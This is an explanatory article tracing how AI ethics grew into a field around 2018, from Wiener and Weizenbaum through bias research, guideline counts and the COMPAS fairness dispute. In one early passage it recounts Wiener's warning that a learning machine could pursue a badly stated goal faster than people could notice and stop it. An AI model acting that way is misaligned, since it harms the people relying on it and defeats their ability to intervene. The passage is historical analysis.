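# How AI ethics became a field around 2018, and why ethical guidelines became central to AI development

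## What is AI ethics, and what existed before 2018?

AI ethics is the study of right and wrong in building and using artificial intelligence, and the practice of applying its conclusions. Scientists and philosophers have written about the morals of intelligent machines since the 1940s, but for about seventy years they were few and received little outside attention. Around 2018 the subject became a field with its own conferences, institutes and funding. In the same years, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, often on questions that earlier writers had raised.

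Artificial intelligence (AI) has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* defines it broadly as any computational system whose complex behaviour helps it reach goals, whether or not a person would need intelligence for the same task. Machine learning is one way of making such systems, in which engineers fit the software to data instead of writing its rules by hand.

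To score loan applications, a bank can have a programmer write down the rules a loan officer would use, such as a limit on debt relative to income. With machine learning, a newer method, the bank instead supplies records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and a program adjusts a set of numerical weights until its scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody picks the weights one by one, and the bank may be unable to explain why one applicant scored 580 and another 620.

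An engineer might ask only how often the score is correct. Someone working in AI ethics asks whether the bank is treating its applicants rightly, including whether it may use a postcode that correlates with race, whether a refused applicant deserves a reason, and who is responsible for a mistake. Researchers in machine ethics try to make machines themselves reason or act morally, so they would ask whether the scoring program could recognise an unjust refusal and avoid issuing it. AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of human control. They would ask what happens when a recession makes the old records useless or fraudsters learn to fool the program, and whether the staff would notice in time to switch it off.

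These borders are loose, and so is the word "ethics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves it for problems where we do not readily know the right answer. That would exclude a bank knowingly cheating its customers, which would be a matter for the courts. Most people in the debate use the word more broadly. Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, observes that it often covers any development that somebody finds morally troubling, including matters that could equally be called social or legal.

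### Principles, guidelines, codes, standards and laws

Writers on AI ethics also use several words for rules, and the differences matter because the penalty for breaking a rule ranges from nothing to a heavy fine. A principle is a general value, such as fairness. A requirement is a specific thing that someone must do or show to honour the principle, such as comparing the bank's refusal rates for men and women every quarter. Both can appear in any of the documents below.

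| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Example for the loan system | What happens when someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Anyone; usually the author of a guideline | "Lending should be fair" | Nothing, unless another rule gives it force |
| Ethical guideline | Companies, governments, professional bodies, campaign groups | Lenders should check their scores for unfair treatment | No legal penalty; perhaps bad publicity |
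| Professional code | A professional body, for its members | Members tell their employer about flaws they know of | The body can reprimand or expel the member |
| Technical standard | A standards body, such as the British Standards Institution | A set procedure for testing the score and recording the results | The product cannot claim to conform, and may lose a certificate or a contract |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority | No refusing credit because of the applicant's sex | Fines, damages or a court order |

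Lawyers call rules that set expectations without legal force "soft law". These rules can become legally binding when a statute or contract requires people to follow them. Professional codes are weaker in computing than in medicine, since a programmer expelled from a professional body can usually keep programming. Because breaking a guideline has so few consequences, critics suspect some of those who write guidelines of "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to look responsible or delay regulation without changing their conduct.

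### From Wiener's warnings to Weizenbaum's refusal

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to the subject through his work on an anti-aircraft cannon during the Second World War. During that work, he and his colleagues developed a science of feedback systems, which he named cybernetics. According to Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener saw that combining this science with the new electronic computers had enormous social and ethical implications, and he began to write and lecture about them soon after the war. *AI Ethics* (Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues, 2021) quotes his 1948 judgement that such machines were "of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". He also worried about employment, and in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he predicted an abrupt and final end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour.

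The deeper argument came a decade later, in Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine therefore stays under its maker's control. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple version gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest total. The learning version periodically stopped to review its past games, worked out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and continued with the new weights. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The loan-scoring program works the same way, but fits its weights to records of past borrowers instead of past games.

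Wiener concluded that people might understand a machine's actions too late, even if they could in principle understand everything it did. The power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who does not know it should be stopped. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner discovers six months late that unsalable bottles have bankrupted him. Wiener also concluded that a machine could pursue the wrong goal. One trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt, he wrote, must first make certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

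Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that still played the endgame poorly, which he supplemented with fairy tales about genies and wishes. But his argument depends only on a fast machine and a badly stated goal, and it has held up well. He gave governments and engineers no immediate practical steps to take, and the article closes by asking scientists to exert their imagination.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the same institute, did propose a rule. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that people should never hand certain tasks to computers. He had been alarmed by his experience with ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that could imitate a psychotherapist's side of a conversation. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, list law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among these tasks. According to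 the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the central distinction is between deciding and choosing: deciding is computation, which can eventually be programmed, while choosing draws on human judgement, which includes emotion and other non-mathematical factors.

Weizenbaum's objection was that a computer gets its knowledge of the world by a different route from a human being, so its intelligence, however great, stays alien to a certain range of human affairs. He thought the book's harshest reviewer, John McCarthy, had mistaken this for a claim that computers are too stupid for the work. McCarthy was one of the four researchers who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed to the page where he had written that he could see no way to put a bound on a computer's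 intelligence.

The two men's real disagreement was over whether the value of therapy lies wholly in its results or partly in one person's attention to another. McCarthy asked what was wrong with letting a machine treat patients if it could cure them. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in the process. He feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to regard themselves as objects, and that a culture that accepted this would end up with a poorer idea of what a person is. His fear about patients' self-image was also a prediction, and he offered no data for it. He admitted that people might disagree with him, but said they would first have to understand his point. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls that at a conference a few years later, Weizenbaum offered computer scientists a minimal version of his position: "Don't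 use computers to do what people ought not do."

### Policy vacuums and hidden values

Wiener and Weizenbaum each argued from particular dangers. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor asked more generally why computers should need an ethics of their own when nobody has written one for washing machines. He answered that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical steps connecting the two. Computers therefore keep giving people new things to do, for which rules are missing or fit badly. Moor called this gap a policy vacuum and made filling it the central task of computer ethics.

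Filling the vacuum takes more than applying an ethical theory, because the concepts involved are usually unclear too. Moor's example was software protection. Before anyone can write a policy, someone has to decide whether a program is an expression of an idea, which copyright would traditionally protect, a process, which patents would cover, or an idea that nobody can own. Moor also limited computer ethics to cases where such a vacuum exists. Stealing an office computer is wrong, but it falls outside the subject because the rules on burglary already cover it.

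Moor expected these policy vacuums to multiply. He compared computing to the Industrial Revolution, in which people first used the new machines for standard jobs, and then the machines changed the jobs themselves. For example, television networks used computers to project the winner of the 1984 US presidential election while more than half the states were still voting. This shifted the question from how well computers count votes to what makes an election fair.

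He also argued, without relying on any such forecast, that most of what a computer does is invisible to the people who use it. Some people exploit this, like the programmer who had a bank's computer pay the leftover fractions of a cent into his own account. Programmers can also build values into a program without meaning any harm. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, sometimes suggested one of the airline's own flights when a better one was available, and a rival, Braniff, sued. Even a programmer who tries to be neutral must decide in what order to list the flights and how many to show at once, and each choice favours somebody. The operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had an accident in 1979, had trained on a simulator whose programmers never made it produce two independent faults at once, which is what the operators faced in the accident. Some calculations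 are also too long to check. Mathematicians at the University of Illinois used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, and nobody could go through the whole computation.

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted these hidden values by origin. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises their scheme, bias in a computer system can be preexisting, technical or emergent. The loan system could have all three. If the bank's officers used to turn down women who would have repaid, a program that learns from their decisions will do the same, which is preexisting bias. If the application form has room for only one employer, people with several part-time jobs will look poorer than they are, which is technical bias. If the bank builds its score on salaried city workers and later uses it on farmers, the bias is emergent because it appears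 only in use. The scheme is useful because the remedies differ. Cleaning up the code will not remove preexisting bias, and no test before launch will find emergent bias. Later writers call all three kinds algorithmic bias, meaning that an automated system systematically treats some groups of people worse or has higher error for them.

### Moral machines or responsible people?

In the 2000s some researchers tried another approach, building ethics into the machine itself. Isaac Asimov had imagined this in fiction with his Three Laws of Robotics of 1942, under which a robot may not injure a human being, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Susan Anderson, a pioneer of machine ethics, who described the goal as a machine whose choices rest on "an ideal ethical principle or set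 of principles". Moor returned to the subject in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), which sorts machines into four levels. The lowest level, where the loan program belongs, covers machines whose use merely has ethical consequences. The second covers machines with safety built into their design, such as autopilots. The third, which machine ethics aimed for, covers machines that represent ethical principles and reason with them. The highest is a full ethical agent, with something like consciousness.

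Attempts to program moral judgment were ingenious but not very successful. In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on moral dilemmas and their accepted answers, hoping it would solve new ones. It had trouble reclassifying cases, and Guarini conceded that learning from cases was not enough. A later program, MoralDM, weighed consequences but became much less sensitive to them when a "sacred value" was at stake. Its developers checked it against psychological studies of what most people decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this produces a model of how people judge, which doesn't show how they should judge. The objection applies to any system that learns morality from majority opinion.

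Robot ethics, which grew up alongside, kept its attention on the people who design, build and use robots, and its clearest product came from Britain. In September 2010 two UK research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, brought together a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint the five rules that the group drew up. In short:

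1. Nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should make them safe and secure.
4. Makers should not use the illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

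The group rejected Asimov's approach because his laws address robots as if they were people, whereas any real law has to address the humans behind them. It therefore wrote rules "for robotics (not robots)". In its commentary on the fifth rule, the group preferred the model of the car, which has a registered keeper, to that of the cat, which does not. The fourth rule was the hardest to draft. It would let a robot toy comfort a lonely person, but it would not let the manufacturer invent "needs" for the toy and charge the family for them.

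Edwards (2010), a technology lawyer who posted her own draft of the rules at the time, described them as a way to start discussion, and nobody in the group thought they were writing law. The group was also concerned about its own reputation. In a message attached to the rules, it warned that bad practice hurts everyone in the field, and cited genetic modification, where scientists had reached a point where nothing they said in the press had any effect. The document shows concern for both the public and the standing of robotics, and both concerns seem sincere. The rules slowly had some effect. The British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its 2016 standard on the ethical design of robots, but they did not appear in a journal until 2017.

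### Why the work stayed small

Before 2018, computer ethics had a textbook, conferences and journals, but Stahl calls it a relatively small field. He notes that its vocabulary never entered public policy, even when governments were legislating on privacy or intellectual property. AI was a minor topic within the field. Borenstein and colleagues found no more than a dozen titles on the ethics of AI in any year up to 2015.

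One reason is that few AI systems were making decisions about people. Moor's examples from 1985 are reservation systems, vote counts and bank interest, and he thought society was only beginning to enter the stage at which computers change institutions. AI also had a bad reputation from about 1975 to 1995, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which adds that work on machine learning was often not called AI. But lenders were using statistical credit scores long before 2018, and in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 already barred them from discriminating by sex. Systems that judged people could be debated as a matter of credit or civil rights, without the term AI ethics.

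The other reason is that the people who built AI and the people who worried about it rarely met. Computer ethicists had their own conferences, such as ETHICOMP and Computer Ethics Philosophical Enquiry, and AI researchers published elsewhere. Borenstein and colleagues add that computer scientists had traditionally not done research on human subjects, so their departments, unlike biology departments, had no culture of considering how "technical" work affects people. The university boards that review such research often knew too little about AI to make up for this. The lack of deployed systems was probably the more important reason, since the separation had lasted for decades and began to weaken only when AI regained its prominence in the mid-2010s.

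### What the later field kept and what it dropped

Much of the older agenda survived in AI ethics. Stahl finds strong continuity in the topics, above all privacy, data protection, security and the wider social consequences of technology, and he accepts that AI ethics can be read as computer ethics with new participants. Moor's concern about calculations that people cannot check became the problem of opaque models, and Friedman and Nissenbaum's analysis of bias continued as the study of algorithmic bias. The British roboticists' insistence that a human always answers for the machine became the demand for accountability. Wiener's concern about giving machines badly stated goals became mostly a topic in AI safety. In *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI, remarked on how strongly Wiener's 1960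 article overlaps with the forum's themes.

Other parts of computer ethics faded. Computer ethicists had put much of their hope in programmers becoming a profession something like medicine, with a body to enforce a code of conduct. Stahl finds this idea much less visible in the debate on AI. The ownership of software, Moor's leading example, had largely become settled commercial practice. Computer ethicists had also argued from established moral theories about duties, consequences or character, while the later field turned to short lists of principles modelled on medical ethics, which seemed to offer practical procedures. Machine ethics continued as a separate specialism.

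Of the early ideas, Weizenbaum's refusal to hand certain tasks to computers lost the most influence. In 1985 the editor of a special journal issue on computer ethics still called the replacement of humans by computers, especially in tasks that need judgement, the subject's central issue. Among the later debates, the one over autonomous weapons is closest to his position, because campaigners want a ban however well the machines might perform.

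## Does the evidence place the field's beginning in 2018?

A subject becomes a field when people can make a career in it. They need a name under which others can find their work, a few texts that every colleague knows, somewhere to publish, and someone to pay them. AI ethics acquired most of these between 2016 and 2021. The best single date is 2018, when the name caught on and the two main conferences opened, although growth had begun in 2016 and the largest numbers came after 2022.

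### The name

Borenstein and colleagues searched Google Scholar, year by year from 1985, for articles and books whose titles included "ethics" or "ethical" along with "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

| Year | Titles found | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2016 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 2017 | 45 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 128 | 2.8 |
| 2019 | 334 | 2.6 |

The search found 147 such titles for the 33 years up to 2017, and nearly as many for 2018 alone. It found 342 for 2020, even though it was run before that year ended.

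Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because AI research as a whole was growing quickly. AI Index (2021), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University, counted 5,478 AI preprints (papers that researchers post online, often before peer review) in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, an average rise of about 45 per cent a year. At that rate, the ten ethics titles of 2015 would have become about 30 in 2018 and 44 in 2019. The general growth in AI research therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the 2018 titles and an eighth of those from 2019. Preprint counts also overstate that general growth, because posting preprints was still becoming more common among researchers. AI journal articles grew by only 19.6 per cent from 2018 to 2019, while the ethics titles grew by 161 per cent.

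A title search follows a phrase more closely than a subject, so it would miss Moor's *What Is Computer Ethics?*, his 2006 article on machine ethics, the British *Principles of robotics*, and any paper that uses the term "algorithmic fairness" instead. Some of the burst must be relabelling by scholars who wrote about AI in 2018 but would have written about computers, robots or big data in 2010. These are serious problems for dating the ideas, but they matter less for dating the field, because a shared label helps turn scattered work into a field.

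*A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2022) found no burst. It used a different database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and found 453 papers from the 2000s and 720 from the 2010s, a rise of 59 per cent. Over the same two decades, the number of Google Scholar titles rose from 30 to 572. But much of the study's collection is probably general robotics, so it is weak evidence of when AI ethics began. The top keywords include "robotics" and "robot", the journal with the most papers is *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, and the most cited paper appeared in *Annals of Surgery* in 2004.

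### Shared texts

Publication of the field's best-known documents, its ethical guidelines, peaked in 2018. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) counted 117 documents of AI principles published from 2015 to 2020, using a list kept by the AI Ethics Lab, a Boston group. Of these, 45 (38 per cent) appeared in 2018. No other year had more than 28, and two of the six years had only two each. Research and professional organisations were among the first to publish, and private companies eventually published the most. Companies including IBM, Google and Facebook issued principles in 2018, as did government agencies in Britain, Australia and the European Union.

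This is better evidence for 2018 than the titles are, because it does not depend on how academics label their papers. But a list of this kind includes only the documents its compilers found, and a two-page company statement counts as much as a long government report.

Scholars then began to review the guidelines, and some of those reviews became standard references. Two recent literature surveys, *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) and *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues, 2026), both cite Thilo Hagendorff's 2020 review of guidelines in their introductions. If the field began when scholars started reviewing guidelines, it began a year or two after the usual date of 2018, since they first needed enough guidelines to compare.

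### Two conferences in one month

Before 2018, anyone who wanted to present work on ethics to AI researchers usually had to get it accepted at a general AI conference, and few did. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading conferences and journals for 28 words, including "ethics", "moral", "privacy", "racist" and "unemployment". They removed by hand the papers that used a word in an unrelated sense.

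In 2017 they found 24 matches at the six big AI and robotics conferences, and the rate was not much above one match per hundred titles at any of them. There was no clear upward trend. At the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the rate was about two per hundred in 2011 and one per hundred in 2017. Searching abstracts as well, which was possible for two of the conferences, made almost no difference.

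The word list leaves out "fairness", so the count could have missed a paper on fair credit scoring, and interest was probably somewhat higher than the count suggests. The data also stop just before 2018. The AI Index extended the data to 2019 and found that the number of matching titles had more than doubled since 2015, while their share of all titles remained low.

Prates and colleagues suggested that the leading conferences might need dedicated ethics tracks, but by the time they wrote, the subject already had conferences of its own. In February 2018, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, held the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. Later that month, the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*, later abbreviated FAccT) met in New York. AIES covered the full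 range of moral and social questions about AI, including machine ethics and the future of work. FAT* concentrated on systems that make decisions about people, such as the loan program, and on whether anyone could check and answer for those decisions.

Both conferences lasted. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes them as the main venues for AI ethics and reports that AIES had published 833 papers and FAccT 942 by July 2025. AI safety still had no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone, so by this test AI ethics became a field first.

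The field is still small by the standards of AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports attendance of about 630 at FAccT in 2025, compared with 26,380 at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. Separate venues for ethics research may also help explain why ethics stayed rare in paper titles at general conferences after 2018, since authors could now send their papers elsewhere.

### Posts, journals and courses

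Institutions that could employ people in the field appeared over several years, with 2018 in the middle. Foundations, private donors and technology companies funded them. Cambridge opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016, and New York University opened the AI Now Institute in 2017. The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018. In 2019 Stanford launched its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and Munich and Oxford each announced an institute for ethics in AI.

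Teaching was patchy even after that. The AI Index asked computer science departments at 73 leading universities what they offered on ethics in the 2019–20 academic year. Only 18 replied, and departments with something to report were presumably more likely to answer. Eleven had held talks or panels on AI ethics, and seven said their university offered a separate course on it.

Specialist journals came later still. Springer published the first issue of *AI and Ethics* in 2021, but most research on the subject appears elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues collected 6,084 articles on AI ethics from 2015 to 2025 using the Web of Science, a large index of academic journals. *AI & Society*, which dates from 1987, published the most, but only 220. None of the twenty or so journals with the most articles deals with AI ethics alone, and several are medical or educational. In 2018, a philosopher writing on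 AI could submit to two new conferences, but the available journals were the ones computer ethicists had been using for years.

### The case for an earlier date

A deep neural network's wide-margin win in a leading image-recognition contest in 2012 contributed to later events, and some accounts start the story there. But the Google Scholar search found seven ethics titles for 2012 and five for 2013, and nobody has pointed to a venue or institute for AI ethics that resulted from the contest.

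The case for 2014 is stronger. Tararina and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues (2024) divided the literature into phases, the second of which began in 2014 after a long "incubation". Some of the founders of FAT* had also been running a small yearly workshop on fairness in machine learning since 2014. So a community was already asking the questions that FAT* would take up, but it was within machine learning and had little connection to the philosophers and lawyers who were writing about AI. There were also only 12 titles that year.

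The strongest alternative to 2018 is 2016. The number of ethics titles doubled that year and at least doubled every year until 2019, so 2016 is the better date if a field begins when its growth does. Several of the field's organisations also date from 2016. Besides the Cambridge centre, large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI that year, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, started an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, which soon proposed four general principles. A study of AI ethics in health care, which Tararina and colleagues also summarise, found the steepest rise after 2015.

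In 2016, AI ethics lacked a common meeting place and enough guidelines to argue about. The field began in 2016 if a field begins when many people start working on a subject, and in 2018 if it begins when they start treating it as one subject. "Around 2018" covers both years and fits the evidence better than a claim that the field began exactly in 2018.

### The larger growth after 2022

The burst of 2018 now looks modest in absolute terms. Tararina and colleagues searched two indexes of academic journals, the Web of Science and Scopus, for articles on the ethics or social effects of AI. In the Web of Science they found 652 articles for 2020, 1,323 for 2022 and 4,296 for 2024, and the Scopus figures are nearly the same. The Web of Science count more than doubled in 2024, while AI publications of all kinds grew by 6.3 per cent that year, according to Stanford HAI. Of the 10,500 articles found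 in the Web of Science from 2020 to early 2025, 71 per cent appeared in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

These numbers can't be read as a continuation of the table of titles, because the search accepted many more terms, including "chatbot", "moral" and "social impact", and picked up many articles that have little to do with ethics. One of the most influential journals in the results is *IEEE Transactions on Geoscience and Remote Sensing*. *BMJ Open*, which publishes many plans for medical studies, has the third-largest number of articles in the Web of Science results. The abstracts of these plans carry a standard heading, "Ethics and dissemination", so the plan for a trial of an AI scanner can count as an article on AI ethics. Such errors inflate the totals, and probably the growth as well if medical trials of AI multiplied in the same years, but they are unlikely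 to explain all of a doubling that appears in both indexes.

Authors who entered the field in 2023 found conferences, institutes and guidelines already in place, and much of their work applied an existing vocabulary to chatbots. The field therefore predates 2023, although someone judging only by volume could date it to that year.

The field's name has become less settled since then. The AI Index called its chapter on the subject "Ethical Challenges of AI Applications" in 2021 and "Responsible AI" by 2025, so a search for "ethics" in titles would now miss some of the same work. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) counts 992 papers under the newer label at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8 per cent. This is close to the overall growth rate of such conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the number of papers at five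 of them increased tenfold between 2014 and 2024, or about 26 per cent a year. Among AI researchers, the subject seems to be roughly keeping its share, and the faster growth is in journals of medicine, education and social science.

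## What did machine learning do that raised new ethical questions?

Lenders were judging people by formula long before 2018, and few AI researchers took an interest. Between 2012 and 2018, software began to judge people in more places, using rules that nobody had written down. Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable weights, became able to process photographs, speech and text that earlier programs handled badly. Companies sold these networks as ready-made services, and by 2017 any programmer could add face analysis from Microsoft or IBM to a product without knowing how it worked.

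### How a learned rule goes wrong

A hiring program that learns from managers' past choices inherits any prejudice in them, the preexisting bias that Friedman and Nissenbaum described in 1996. Barocas and Selbst (2016) explained the problem to American lawyers in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They argued that even where no manager was prejudiced, the data may reflect bias in society at large, and a useful pattern that the program discovers may be an old pattern of exclusion. Usually nobody intends the result, which makes its source hard to find and hard to explain to a court.

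The law was poorly prepared for this, a gap much like the policy vacuums James Moor had described. Under American employment law, an applicant who cannot prove intent to discriminate has to argue that a hiring practice falls more heavily on one group. But the employer can defend the practice as a business necessity if it predicts how well people will do the job, and these programs are built to find whatever predicts the outcome. Barocas and Selbst concluded that the law appears to permit their use, even where the correlations come from past prejudice or faulty data.

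Programs can also pick up bias from data that contains no decisions. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an experiment in which researchers built a program to complete analogies. The program used Word2Vec, a popular tool that represents words as lists of numbers based on how people use them in text. Given "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", it supplied "homemaker". Any product built on Word2Vec, such as a search engine for CVs, could inherit the association.

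Someone who suspects a program of bias may find it hard to learn how the program reached its decisions. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three causes of this opacity. A company or government may keep the program secret, the people affected may lack the training to read it, or the machine learning may work in ways that even a trained reader can't understand. The third cause was the newest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expert will typically not know how a learning system identified a particular pattern, or even what the pattern is.

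Scale makes each of these faults more serious. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants at one desk, and they can try another branch. If every branch uses the same program, they face the same mistakes at each one. Buolamwini and Gebru report that the face recognition networks of American police forces already covered at least 117 million people. But a shared program has one advantage, because an outsider can test it on thousands of cases and publish the results. Two such tests did more than any others to shape the field.

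### COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS, a score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when the owner's mother shouted. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools worth $86 and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden a high risk and Prater a low one. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

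The scores affected people's sentences. In 2013 a Wisconsin prosecutor and defence lawyer agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS results, called them "about as bad as it could be", and gave him two years in state prison. Judges were supposed to use the scores mainly to decide who was suitable for probation or treatment.

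COMPAS did not use deep learning. Its maker, Northpointe, was founded in 1989, and New York State began trying the score on people on probation in 2001. The case belongs to the history of machine learning because it raised the same questions as newer systems and because researchers could get the data. It also shows the simplest kind of opacity, commercial secrecy. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment but would not release the calculation, so outsiders kept guessing how the questionnaire's 137 items affected the score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company, by then trading as equivant, complained that a 2018 journal article had counted all 137 items as inputs to the risk score when the great majority were not.

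None of the questions asked about race, but several asked about circumstances that differ by race in the United States, such as whether a parent had been to prison. Tim Brennan, who helped create COMPAS, told the reporters that a score becomes less accurate if it leaves out items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the test. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labelled scores of 5 and above medium or high, and ProPublica treated them all as "higher risk". Its comparison of errors included 7,214 people, of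 whom 6,150 were black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score, and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe based its defence on the third row, which shows that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups and slightly more often correct for black defendants. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

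Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had lumped medium scores together with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the disparity grew when only high scores counted. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it reports, black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The reporters added that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score even after they adjusted for criminal history, later reoffending, age and sex.

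Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the data. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the sample and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake lowers the figures in the third row, barely changes the second, and does not change the first, which counts only people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

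### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were describing the same fact. Her argument rests on a formula that holds for any yes-or-no prediction about any group:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
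- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low risk.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score labels high risk.

The formula follows from counting people. Reoffenders make up a share p of the group, and the score labels a share 1−FNR of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk label, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong high-risk labels divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, who make up a share 1−p of the group.

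Suppose a score is used to predict reoffending in two groups of 3,000 defendants each. In both groups, 60 per cent of the defendants it flags go on to reoffend (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 0.6), and it misses 35 per cent of those who reoffend (a false negative rate, or FNR, of 0.35). Half of group A reoffends, and 40 per cent of group B does.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.4) |
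|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders correctly labelled high risk (65%) | 975 | 780 |
| Wrong high-risk labels (two for every three correct ones) | 650 | 520 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 650/1,500 = 43% | 520/1,800 = 29% |

People labeled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Group A still has a much higher false positive rate because it has more reoffenders. The ratio of wrong to correct high-risk labels is the same in both groups, so correctly labeling more reoffenders in Group A also means wrongly labeling more people who don't reoffend. Group A has fewer such people, so a larger share of them are wrongly labeled.

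Making the false positive rates equal would mean giving up either equal PPVs or equal miss rates. If group A's false positive rate fell to 29 per cent while the score still caught 65 per cent of its reoffenders, the PPV would have to be 69 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B. A judge would then have a reason to treat two defendants with the same label differently because of their group. If the PPV instead stayed at 60 per cent in both groups, the score would miss 57 per cent of group A's reoffenders and 35 per cent of group B's.

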